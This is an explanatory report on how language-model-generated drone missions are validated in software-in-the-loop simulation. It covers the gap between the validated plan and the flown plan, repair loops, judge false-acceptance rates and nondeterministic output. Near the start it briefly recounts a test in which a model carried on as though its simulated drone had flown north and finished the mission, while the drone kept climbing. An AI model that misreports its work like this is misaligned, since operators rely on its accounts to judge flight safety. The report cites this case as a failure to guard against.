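# The gap between the drone plan tested in simulation and the plan actually flown

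## How a language model's drone mission gets from request to flight

Small drones have long been able to fly without a pilot steering them. An operator marks points on a map, and ground software turns the points into a list of instructions. The *autopilot*, the software on the aircraft that keeps it stable and carries out commands, then works through the list. With a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the operator instead types or says what the flight is for, and the model writes the instructions. *AI Large Language Models for control of uncrewed aerial systems* (Crase, Pywell and Rosser, 2025) gives the example of a shark patrol along 100 km of coastline, which a person would otherwise have to lay out by hand as hundreds of points.

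Their tests also show why a simulated flight usually comes first. The models could write working flight code, but not reliably on the first attempt. In one failure, the simulated drone kept climbing, while the model continued as though the drone had flown north and finished the mission. Crase and colleagues therefore propose simulating each generated mission and checking the outcome before sending the mission to the real aircraft.

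A check of that kind is evidence about one particular plan. Here, a *plan* is whatever tells the aircraft what to do, whether a list, a program or a series of live commands. The *validated plan* is the exact plan that someone simulated and accepted. The *flown plan* is the one the aircraft carries out, including any changes made in the air. The two may not match, and the difference between them is the *plan gap*.

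### One request, from words to motors

For example, an operator might want to inspect a 40 m mast with a quadcopter (a drone with four rotors). The request is to climb to 30 m above the takeoff point, fly one circle around the mast at a radius of 15 m, then return and land.

Software combines the operator's request with other information in a *prompt*, the full text that the model receives. *AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026) expresses this step as P = f(M, A, C), where the generated program P depends on the operator's request M, descriptions A of the commands that the drone platform accepts, and context C. Part of C consists of fixed rules that stay the same from mission to mission, such as the coordinate system and altitude limits. The rest describes current conditions, including battery endurance, active sensors, available computers, obstacles and permitted corridors. On five missions that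 combined flying with image analysis, the system succeeded 8% of the time with the fixed rules alone and 100% of the time with the full context. Much of what shapes the plan is therefore material that the operator never typed, such as the mast's coordinates in the mast request.

How much of the plan the model writes varies between systems. In *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the model only interprets the request, and conventional algorithms choose the route, lay waypoints around restricted airspace, and add takeoff and landing patterns. In other systems, the model writes every coordinate itself.

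Simple rule checks can catch gross errors at this point. Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, built a pipeline that generates missions for testing drones. It checks for missing fields and out-of-range values, including altitudes above 400 feet and speeds above 30 mph, and sends any errors back to the model to correct.

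The simulator then flies any plan that passes these checks. A person or a program compares the record of that flight with the requirements and accepts or rejects the plan. If the plan is accepted, ground software uploads it or starts the program that will send the commands. The operator *arms* the aircraft, which allows the motors to spin, and the flight begins. Crase and colleagues note that switching the software from the simulated drone to the real one can be as simple as changing the port or network address that receives the commands. This makes it easy to send the same plan to both, but does not ensure that anyone will.

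### Three forms of plan, and who holds each

The oldest form is a list of stored *mission items*. ArduPilot and PX4, the two dominant open-source autopilots, both use the MAVLink messaging standard. MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol* defines an item as one command with up to seven parameters, such as a waypoint's latitude, longitude and altitude. After upload, the autopilot holds the whole list and needs no further input from the model. The mast circle becomes a ring of waypoints in this form, because the protocol's "loiter" items make a fixed-wing aircraft circle a point but make a multicopter stop there. With a waypoint every ten degrees, the straight legs between them stay within 6 cm of the true circle.

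A model can instead write a program, usually in Python, that runs on a laptop on the ground or on a *companion computer*, a small computer that the drone carries beside its autopilot. The program sends commands as it runs, so the full plan is stored on that computer and the autopilot has only the latest command. Programs can also branch. In one mission in Astu and Simmhan, the drone sweeps an area and switches to following a person when its detector finds a high-visibility vest, so the same program produces a different flight path if the person stands somewhere else.

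Some systems restrict what such a program can contain. TypeFly makes the model write in MiniSpec, a small drone language with primitives such as takeoff, move, rotate and sense. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), this brings generation time below 500 milliseconds, about a tenth of what unrestricted code takes. At that speed a model can write a new plan during flight, which is convenient for the operator, but earlier simulations may not have tested that plan.

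With live *tool calls*, there is no finished plan before takeoff. The model has a menu of functions such as "take off" and "go to this point". It requests one, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and the model picks the next, until it declares the mission complete. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) built such a loop in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. They found that in multi-step missions the starting point, the legs and the test for completion existed only in the model's context window, the text it is currently working from. A simulated run of the mast mission therefore leaves behind a transcript of the calls the model made in that run.

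Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026), in *PEACE*, describe a compromise in which a single model call writes the complete, ordered list of tool calls and a separate executor sends them in turn. For example, "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters" becomes takeoff(5) followed by forward(3). The whole plan can be simulated before the flight, and the drone flies that plan unless a call fails. If one does, the software prompts the model again with a new snapshot of the aircraft and its surroundings.

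Live control by the model is less common, at least in published work. In twelve of the 22 earlier systems that Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed, the model produces a program, a mission file or a parsed request once and then takes no further part in controlling the flight. That output exists before takeoff, so an operator could test it and keep it.

### Software-in-the-loop simulation and its record

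The usual test before flight is *software-in-the-loop* (SITL) simulation, in which the real autopilot software flies a simulated aircraft in a simulated world. ArduPilot's *SITL Simulator (Software in the Loop)* describes it as a build of the autopilot code that runs on an ordinary PC and gets its sensor data from a flight dynamics model, a set of equations for how the aircraft moves.

The simulator and the autopilot code run in a loop. The simulator works out where the aircraft is and produces the readings its accelerometers, gyroscopes and GPS receiver would give. The autopilot code estimates position and attitude from those readings and computes motor commands. The simulator applies the commands to the modelled aircraft, advances the simulation by a fraction of a second, and produces new readings. PX4's *Simulation* explains that its autopilot and simulator run in lockstep, so neither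 gets ahead of the other, and that they can run faster than real time. Ground stations and external programs connect to the simulated PX4 as they would to a real vehicle, so a generated mission can run against it without modification.

Duvvuru and colleagues describe two kinds of log from each run. The application's log contains timestamped events, such as a move to the next waypoint. The flight controller's log contains warnings and sensor data over time. A simulator can also record the aircraft's true position, attitude and speed, which the PX4 project suggests logging for comparison with the autopilot's estimates. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) also records the aircraft's interactions with its environment.

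What an operator wants out of all this is a set of *margins*. A margin is how far the simulated flight stayed from breaking a requirement, in that requirement's own units. The mast mission has these requirements:

- The aircraft must stay outside a keep-out cylinder of radius 6 m around the mast's axis.
- It must clear a neighbouring roof that lies under the circle and stands 20 m above the takeoff point.
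- It must stay inside a *geofence*, a boundary that the aircraft or its server refuses to let it cross, with a radius of 60 m and a ceiling of 50 m.
- It must land with at least 20% of its battery left.

In the simulated flight, the aircraft strays at most 2 m from its commanded path in any direction and lands with 30% battery. It therefore stays at least 15 − 2 = 13 m from the mast's axis, at least 7 m outside the keep-out cylinder.

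| Requirement | Limit | Worst case in simulation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mast's axis | at least 6 m | 13 m | 7 m |
| Height over the roof | above 20 m | 28 m | 8 m |
| Geofence ceiling | at most 50 m | 32 m | 18 m |
| Battery at landing | at least 20% | 30% | 10 percentage points |

The geofence's side wall is further away than any of these distances, so the smallest margin in metres is the 7 m at the mast.

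### Plan gap and simulator error

A real flight can depart from this record for two separate reasons that are easy to confuse. One is *simulator error*, the difference between the simulated and real flights of the same plan. Researchers measure it by holding the plan fixed. In the *AirSim* (2017) experiments, a simulated quadrotor flew a square with 5 m sides and a circle of 10 m radius, a real one then flew on the same commands, and the researchers compared the tracks.

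*AgiPIX* (2026) makes such a comparison for an inspection drone flying at up to 6 m/s under a motion-capture system. On a figure of eight, the drone's typical deviation from its reference path was 0.064 m in simulation and 0.140 m in reality. On a rising and falling spiral, it was 0.037 m and 0.105 m. The real aircraft's deviation was two to three times larger, but the difference was only 7 or 8 centimetres, about 1% of a 7 m margin.

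Those are favourable conditions, though. Simulations often leave out the weather. *ROScopter* (2026) reports comparable tracks for a three-waypoint mission flown in simulation and in the real world with identical software and settings, but only the real flight had wind, and it was mild. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026), conducted wholly in SITL, lists what its simulation omitted, including a full model of gusts and turbulence, realistic effects of vibration and temperature on the sensors, delays in the motor controllers, and voltage drops. At the mast, effects like these could turn 2 m of straying into 3 m, or use up some of the spare battery.

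Better physics reduces simulator error but not the plan gap. Suppose the simulator is perfect, but the plan that reaches the aircraft has a circle of radius 8 m where the validated plan had 15 m. With the same 2 m of straying, the aircraft can come within 6 m of the axis. That is the edge of the keep-out cylinder, so the margin is zero even though the simulation of the 15 m circle was accurate.

Published field trials can mix the plan gap with simulator error. The delivery mission in Astu and Simmhan covered 600 m at an altitude of 10 m and a speed of 2 m/s in the simulator, but 42 m at 2 m altitude and 0.25 m/s on an outdoor field. Shrinking a first real flight is sensible, but a difference between those two flights could come from the simulator, the change of mission, or both, and comparing the flights alone can't show which. This report is about the plan gap, and simulator error matters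 here mainly because both use up the same margins.

### How the gap opens

One way the flown plan can differ from the tested one is *regeneration*, in which the system asks the model for the whole plan again before takeoff. This happens easily when software saves the operator's request but not the model's answer. The model may give a different answer to the same request, and the context in the prompt may have changed since the simulation. The repair process that Crase and colleagues describe adds a more mundane risk, that the drone flies the wrong version. When a simulated flight fails, the model revises the code and tries again, so by the time one version passes, the disk may also hold earlier versions that failed.

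In *alteration after approval*, a person or a piece of software, not the model, edits the plan after it passes. In the system of Yuan and colleagues, the pilot can still move waypoints by hand once the path is on the control platform. This is useful because a pilot on site may see a crane that no map shows, but the simulated flight went through the old waypoint. A small edit can also cause a large error. A MAVLink item stores its altitude in one field and the reference for that altitude in another, so 30 can mean 30 m above the takeoff point or 30 m above sea level. If the takeoff point is 25 m above sea level, using sea level by mistake puts the mast circle 5 m off the ground, with a 20 m roof in the way.

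*Replanning* changes the plan after takeoff, because of new instructions or new observations. For example, the operator may see rust on the mast and ask for a second, closer circle, or a tool call may fail, which sends the executor in Uysal and colleagues back to the model. With live tool calls, the model chooses every step based on the last result, so planning and replanning are hard to tell apart. Crase and colleagues suggest running the simulator on the ground-station laptop during the flight, to test new code before sending it to the aircraft. For the first two kinds of change, an operator can take as long as necessary to compare the plans on the ground, but a replanned mission has to pass its check while the aircraft is in the air and using up its battery.

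## What a simulation pass is evidence about

Suppose the mast mission has passed its simulated flight with 7 m to spare. An operator who wants to rely on that pass could take it to support any of these claims:

- The *plan claim*: this plan, the one that flew in the simulator, is acceptable.
- The *generator claim*: a plan that this model writes in this setup is acceptable with some probability p.
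- The *envelope claim*: every plan within certain limits is acceptable, for example every circle around the mast with a radius between 12 and 20 m.

Checking one simulated flight against the requirements tests only the claim about that plan. If the simulator includes random wind or sensor noise, it is worth flying the plan several times to see how much the margins vary. But even 300 flights of the same plan provide no evidence about what the model would write next time.

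To test the generator claim, the operator has to have the model write many plans, each from a fresh request, then simulate them all and count the failures. The envelope claim needs an argument about the worst case, because there are infinitely many circles between 12 and 20 m and no number of simulated flights can cover them all.

People say "the mast mission passed" for both the plan claim and the generator claim, so the two are easy to confuse. The difference matters once the software regenerates the plan.

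### What counts as the same plan

The plan claim applies to the real flight only if the aircraft flies the same plan, and "the same" can mean several things. The table lists these meanings from strictest to loosest.

| Sense | Two plans are the same if | Change to the mast plan that this sense allows and the stricter ones don't |
|---|---|---|
| Same bytes | their files match exactly | none |
| Same commands | the autopilot receives the same instructions in the same order | an extra comment in the program |
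| Same path within a tolerance | the aircraft stays within a set distance of the tested path | 72 waypoints around the circle instead of 36 |
| Same outcome | both flights meet the same requirements | flying the circle in the opposite direction |

Plans that match by a strict standard, such as having identical files, don't always match by a looser one, such as giving the autopilot identical commands. Identical files do give identical commands if the plan is a stored list of mission items, but they may not if the plan is a program that branches on camera input.

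A path tolerance is useful only if it is smaller than the margins. At the mast, a flight that stays within 2 m of the tested path keeps at least 5 m of the 7 m margin.

Researchers set this tolerance very differently. For missions with a known correct route, Astu and colleagues require the same number of waypoints as the reference, each within 2 m of its counterpart. Astu and Simmhan allow 0.2 m, so a path that is consistently 1 m off would pass the first test and fail the second. *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation* (Wang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) compares actions instead. Each action must produce the correct change in position and heading, and one wrong action fails the whole task. In one of their tests, 97% of the actions were correct but only 85% of the tasks were free of errors.

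Sameness of outcome is the loosest sense in which two plans can be the same, and often the only workable one, because two good surveys of a field may share no waypoints. But it covers only the requirements that someone wrote down. If nobody listed the car park beside the mast as a place to avoid, two plans can count as the same even though only one of them crosses it. Two plans can also meet the same requirement by different margins, since landing with 30% battery and landing with 21% both satisfy a 20% minimum.

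### How often generated missions pass

Astu and colleagues measured how often generated missions pass on the first attempt and how often they pass after checking and repair. Their system, AeroEval, tests each program in stages. A parser checks for syntax errors, and another check looks for commands that the drone platform doesn't have. A language model then compares the program with the request to find missing parts, such as the return leg of a delivery. If the program passes, it runs in a simulator, and a further check examines the simulated flight. After any failure, AeroEval sends a diagnosis to the generating model, which writes a new program. The new program starts again at the parser, because fixing the route, for example, may break something else.

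The tests used two simulators. In AirSim, the system flew 20 navigation tasks with known correct routes, and ordinary code compared each flight with its route. In Gazebo, it flew five types of longer mission, most of which also involved image analysis. These had no single correct route, so a language model judged each flight from a list of positions, headings and hovering times, along with a written description of the obstacles. It had to infer from these whether, say, the drone flew through a building.

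Each of the five mission types had ten independent runs, with at most 15 programs per run. For comparison, AeroGen, the generator inside the system, also had ten runs per mission, with one attempt per run. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from January 2025, wrote and judged the programs.

| Mission | One attempt | With checking and repair | Programs written during repair | Programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
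| Delivery to several addresses | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 60 | 13 |
| Farm survey | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 75 | 9 |
| Cable inspection | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Radio-tower inspection | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 128 | 6 |
| Search and track | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 19 | 10 |
| All | 17 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 293 | 48 |

Checking and repair raised the success rate from 34% to 88%. With the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 42% to 94%. AeroEval completed 19 of the 20 navigation tasks, while an earlier system that also used simulator feedback completed 11.

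The counts also show that reading a program can't replace flying it. Of the 293 programs, 151 passed all the pre-simulation checks, but only 48 passed the whole process. In a separate experiment without the check on the flight, eight of ten delivery programs took the direct route and hit a building, and all ten farm surveys started from the wrong edge of the field.

Astu and colleagues report both 48 of 293 (16.4%) and 44 of 293 (15.0%) as the number of accepted programs. The mission totals add up to 48. The 44 matches the number of successful runs, so it probably counts one accepted program per run. The four extra programs, three for deliveries and one for a farm survey, are odd if a run stops at its first acceptance. The difference is too small to affect anything below.

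A bigger reservation is that "success" here means acceptance by AeroEval's own checks. Experts labelled 15 of the simulated flights and rejected 12 of them. The language-model judge accepted three of those 12, a false-acceptance rate of 25%, though with so few flights the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 53%. Running the judge again would not have helped much. Over three runs on every flight, it gave the same verdict each time on 14 of the 15, so at least two of its three wrong acceptances were stable. For a requirement such as staying 6 m from the mast's axis, ordinary code can measure the distance without a language model.

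### The accepted plan as a survivor

The 34% and the 88% come from different processes. A delivery run in AeroEval went through six programs on average. At the end of a run, the operator has the program that passed, and if the aircraft flies that program, the simulated flight is evidence about the real one.

If the software regenerates the plan at takeoff, the new program hasn't been through any of the checks. It comes from the process that succeeded in 17 of 50 runs, and the tested program's good record doesn't apply to it. The repair loop found an acceptable program by discarding the others, without changing the model. Unless the prompt now includes that program or the diagnoses, the next attempt has the same chance of success as the first. In the extreme case, radio-tower inspection, the loop found an acceptable program in six of ten runs, while single attempts produced none in ten.

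The software could instead rerun the whole loop before takeoff. That would be sound, because it would end with another tested plan, but in these experiments a successful run took between two minutes and 2.4 hours.

Better models narrow the gap between a plan that passed simulation and a newly generated one. Astu and Simmhan report 25 successes in 25 single attempts on five missions with GPT-5.5, and the same with Claude Opus 4.8. But these rates depend heavily on the setup. In the same experiments, o3-mini succeeded in 64% of single attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 92%. In AeroEval, the same generator succeeded in only 34% and 42% with those two models. Success was judged differently in the two sets of experiments, and an obstacle also varied across AeroEval's runs. Whatever the cause, an operator can't apply a pass rate from one setup to another.

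Selection also weakens the evidence for the survivor itself, because every new attempt gives the judge another chance to accept a bad plan. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out how much this matters. Let ε be the share of candidate plans that are bad, a the probability that the judge accepts a bad plan, and r the probability that it rejects a good one. If the loop repeats until the judge accepts something, the probability that the accepted plan is bad is

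q = εa / [(1 − ε)(1 − r) + εa].

Suppose a judge accepts a quarter of bad plans and never rejects a good one. If two thirds of the candidates are bad, the fraction of accepted plans that are bad is q = (2/3 × 1/4) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4) = 1/3. If only 1% of the candidates are bad, q is about 0.25%. With the same judge, an accepted plan is far less likely to be bad when the generator produces fewer bad plans.

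*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern in programming tasks. Among programs that passed a basic set of tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to fail a fuller set, and no number of further attempts could remove the problem. Drone operators therefore have reason to record the number of failed attempts. If the model needed thirteen tries at a mission, ε for that mission is probably high, and the accepted plan deserves a closer look than one that passed the first time.

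The formula assumes independent attempts and a judge with the same error rates for every plan. AeroEval meets neither condition exactly. Its repairs build on earlier failures, and the 25% false-acceptance rate can't hold for every mission. The judge accepted six of the 70 radio-tower programs that reached it, but a 25% rate would have let through about 17 even if all 70 had been bad.

Repair loops have gone badly wrong in other fields. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) tested one on 36 failed video clips. The judge ended up passing every clip, while human labels put the true pass rate at 28%. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, studied loops for mathematics, code and tool use. In a deliberately difficult mathematics setting, five compulsory rounds of repair cut the share of correct answers from 70% to 12%, because the repairs broke answers that had been right.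 When the loop stopped as soon as most of the judge's votes were favourable, the share stayed at 69%. This is a reason not to keep revising a mission that has already passed, but the 12% is not a forecast for drones, because AeroEval also stops on acceptance and its judge has a simulated flight to look at.

### How many passes a generator claim needs

Suppose the operator does want to make a claim about the generator, and simulates n independently written plans without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

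(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Plans simulated, all passing | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

So the 25 successes in 25 attempts are compatible with a generator that fails one time in nine. Quality Digest gives the same relationship as n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where n is the number of straight passes needed, C is the confidence and R is the required pass rate. Showing a 99% pass rate at 95% confidence takes 299 straight passes, since ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) is 298.1, rounded up.

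One failure raises the requirement to 473 plans. A generator also needs a true pass rate well above 99% to have a good chance of passing all 299 attempts. Even at 99.9%, it would fail at least once about a quarter of the time.

A small sample that includes some failures needs a two-sided confidence interval. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the 95% intervals for ten trials, which is also the number of runs per mission in AeroEval. Ten successes are compatible with true success rates from 72% to 100%, six with 31% to 83%, and none with 0% to 28%. The improvement on radio-tower inspection, from zero successes to six, is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but the improvement on cable inspection, from nine to ten, could easily be chance.

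Medical researchers use the 3/n rule for side effects that a trial didn't observe, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* pairs it with the question of how thoroughly anyone looked for them. For drone simulations, the equivalent question is how well the judge detects bad plans. If the judge misses a quarter of them at random, the upper limit on the true failure rate after 299 passes rises only from 1% to about 1.3%. If the judge cannot detect one kind of fault, such as crossing the car park that nobody listed, even 3,000 passes provide no evidence about how often that fault occurs.

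The calculation also needs the draws to be independent and to come from the same process as the plan that will fly. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned control policies, resets its simulator to a fresh random state before every trial for this reason. A language model's plans need the same care:

- **Model.** The provider may update the model while keeping its name, and the earlier draws then describe a model that is no longer in use.
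- **Prompt and context.** A new obstacle or battery reading changes the prompt, and the effect can be large, as AeroGen's 8% success rate without the current conditions showed.
- **Missions.** If all 299 draws answer the mast request, the 1% applies to the mast request.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook. An operator who tests 30 missions with ten plans each has 300 passes but only 30 missions. Even if every plan passes, nearly 10% of untried missions could still have problems. Results can vary widely between missions. AeroEval's average for single attempts was 34%, but one mission scored 90% and another scored zero.

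*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses a formal version of this problem in control theory, where controllers change between rounds of operation. A statistical guarantee calibrated on one version doesn't directly hold for the next, because the new controller produces different trajectories, so the method adds an allowance for how far the two versions can differ. An operator usually has no such figure for two versions of a language model, so the safe course is to start counting simulation runs again with the new version.

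### Whether many simulated draws can replace freezing

If 299 plans in a row have passed, *freezing* the mission (keeping the validated plan unchanged until it flies) may seem unnecessary. On this reasoning, any new plan would have about a 99% chance of being acceptable, and the aircraft could take off with a plan that reflects the latest conditions instead of one from last week.

The arithmetic is right, but it describes the average over many plans, and each flight uses only one. If the model writes a bad plan at takeoff, the 299 good ones don't make that flight safer. If each flight uses a new plan with a 1% failure rate, the chance of at least one bad plan in 100 flights is 63%.

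Simulating the particular plan improves on this. Suppose 1% of a generator's plans are bad and the judge, as before, misses a quarter of bad plans. Passing simulation then lowers the probability that a plan is bad from 1% to about 0.25%, provided nobody changes the plan afterwards. This takes one simulated flight, whereas the claim about the generator took 299. For a mission like Astu and Simmhan's 57-minute radio-tower inspection, 299 flights come to nearly 12 days of simulated time, although running simulations in parallel would shorten the wait.

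Wanting an up-to-date plan also weakens the objection. An operator has little reason to ask for a new plan unless conditions have changed since the tests, and if they have, the earlier draws came from different prompts and the 99% may no longer apply. Varying the wind, battery level and obstacles across the 299 draws would broaden the claim, but only to the kinds of conditions that someone thought to include. If a crane has appeared beside the mast, it makes more sense to generate a new plan, simulate it with the crane in place, and freeze it.

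If the judge wrongly accepts a plan and the operator freezes it and flies it every week, the same fault comes back every week, while regenerated plans would mostly be free of it. But people can learn from a repeated plan. A supervised first flight may expose the fault, and each good flight afterwards adds evidence about the plan that will fly next time, whereas a regenerated plan has never flown before.

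Simulating many missions is most valuable when there is no finished plan to freeze, as with live tool calls or replanning in the air. The operator then can't make a claim about the specific plan in advance, and the pass rate across the simulated missions may be the best evidence available.

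## Why a plan generated again at takeoff can differ

Suppose the mast mission passes its simulated flight on Tuesday. On Thursday, just before takeoff, the ground software asks the model for a plan again. The new plan can differ because the model can answer the same prompt in more than one way, because the provider may have changed the model since Tuesday, or because the prompt may contain new information about the battery, the weather or the site.

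### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens and T is the *temperature*, a setting that the sender of the request can often choose. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This is called *sampling*.

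For example, suppose the model is about to write the radius of the mast circle. Only "15" and "12" have a realistic chance, and the score for "15" is 3 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "15" about 95% of the time. This falls to 82% at a temperature of 2 and rises to 99.8% at 0.5. If the drone again strays by 2 m, a 12 m circle would leave a margin of 12 − 2 − 6 = 4 m at the keep-out cylinder, compared with 7 m in the tested plan.

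Each such choice will usually come out the same way, but a mission contains many. If a plan depends on 40 independent choices, and each has a 1% chance of differing from the tested plan, about a third of new plans will differ in at least one choice.

Experiments with drones often leave sampling switched on. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in simulated missions at a temperature of 0.7, with three runs of each mission. The models chose every move based on the latest camera images. In a setup like this, one different token can change both the current move and the images used to choose the next one. If a model writes "forward 12 m" in one run and "forward 20 m" in another, the two runs have different inputs from then on.

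### Why temperature zero is not enough

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%. At exactly zero, the software picks that token every time, a method called *greedy decoding*. In theory, the same prompt then always produces the same plan.

Some models don't let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 has a temperature users can't change, and Astu and colleagues couldn't set it for the models in AeroEval either.

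Where the setting exists, the remaining variation comes from the arithmetic. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from an AI company, traces the variation from the server's workload to the finished text:

1. A server processes requests from many users together, in *batches*. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, which a drone operator can neither see nor control.
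2. The model's scores come from adding up long lists of numbers. With a large batch, each core of the processor can work out whole sums on its own. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the partial results. The numbers are then added in a different order.
3. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order affects the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds the fours one at a time, each result of 1,234 rounds back to 1,230. If it adds the fours together first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.
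4. The scores therefore shift slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied for first place, the shift can swap them, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the new token.

A user who sends the same request twice can get different results because other people's requests change the batch. If the server received exactly the same requests from everyone, its results would be repeatable. A common explanation had been that the hardware's parallel cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics processor (GPU), every result was identical to the last bit.

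To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Later splits produced the rest of the 80 answers.

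The fix is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. For one kind of sum, standard software splits the list evenly into as many pieces as are needed to keep the cores busy, for example 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250. At another load, it may use a different number of pieces. The repeatable version always cuts the list every 256 entries, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With similar changes throughout the model, all 1,000 answers were identical.

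The fix makes the server slower. In a speed test with a smaller model on one GPU, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. The slowdown hardly matters to an operator who needs one plan, though it does matter to a company serving millions of users.

A bigger obstacle for the operator is that the fix has to run on the server, so they need either an open model on their own machine or a provider that offers repeatable output. Even then, repeatability is guaranteed only for one combination of hardware and software. A different GPU or a new version of the software library can give a different answer, although it will give that answer every time. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) lists two newer methods, LLM-42 and CoRun, that also try to reduce the variation at its source.

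### Reasoning models and numerical precision

Small arithmetic differences matter more in reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer. One different token near the start can change all the later steps.

Yuan, Li and colleagues measured this with four small open models at temperature zero in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (NeurIPS machine-learning conference, 2025). They ran each model in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They also varied the arithmetic precision. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit FP32 keeps about seven.

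| Model, on a set of competition mathematics problems | Spread in accuracy, BF16 | Spread in answer length, BF16 | Both spreads, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 percentage points | 9,190 tokens | zero |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (not reasoning) | 1.7 percentage points | 211 tokens | zero |

The spreads are standard deviations across the 12 setups. The comparison of answer lengths is a little unfair because the reasoning model could write up to 32,768 tokens and the other model only 2,048. On some other tests, a small spread remained even with FP32, so higher precision greatly reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

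In the first of two runs, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" narrowly led, 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on.

Yuan, Li and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to how the GPU schedules its parallel work. Thinking Machines quotes that passage and rejects the explanation, for the reason given above. The measurements don't settle the disagreement, because each setup changed the batch size or the hardware. Either way, an operator using a hosted service faces the same problem, because the service controls both the batch size and the hardware.

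When sampling is on, the variation also matters most at close ties. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several GPUs, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. In the mast mission, the request gives a radius of 15 m, so the probability of writing "15" should be close to 1. The request doesn't include the direction of flight, the number of waypoints or the speed, so these are more likely to change between plans. An operator can reduce the variation by specifying them.

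### Different wording and different flights

A drone program's text can change without changing the flight. The 80 different answers about Feynman included "Queens, New York" and "New York City", which are both correct, and two drone programs can likewise differ only in their comments or variable names. Much of the research counts every difference in the text. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), for example, found a unique answer in nearly every run at higher temperatures, but it measured only word choice and warns that this doesn't capture changes in meaning.

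A more useful test, proposed in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, is whether the runs differ in properties that matter to the process they control. For a drone, this test uses one of the looser senses of "the same plan", such as the same commands or the same path within a tolerance. An operator can compare two mission lists item by item. For two programs without branches, it is enough to run both in the simulator and compare the commands that reach the autopilot.

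The best evidence that the same model can act differently from one run to the next comes from a simulated aircraft cockpit. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency-procedure tasks, three times each. In 31% of the 876 model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Many failures came from leaving out a step. For ten of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missing from a failed run appeared in at least one of the model's other two attempts at the task, so the models were evidently able to carry out those steps.

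Average success rates can hide how much a model's results vary between attempts. Two of the models succeeded in 58.9% and 59.4% of runs, but the first passed all three attempts on 51% of the tasks and the second on only 43%. An operator who regenerates the plan before every flight would be better off with the first model, even though its average is slightly lower.

There is less evidence for drones. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) raises the design concern that identical inputs may lead to different behaviour in a swarm, but does not measure it. The single attempts at search and track by Astu and colleagues come closer to a measurement, because the instructions stayed almost the same from run to run. Half of the attempts succeeded, though the one obstacle setting that varied may account for some of the difference in outcomes.

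On easier tasks, the variation may not matter much. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three runs, and about 96% of the cases were valid each time. The number of valid cases stayed the same in every run for 33 of the requirements but changed for the other ten. A stable average is useful to someone who needs hundreds of outputs, but a drone operator can't use it to predict whether the next plan will match the last one.

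### A different model under the same name

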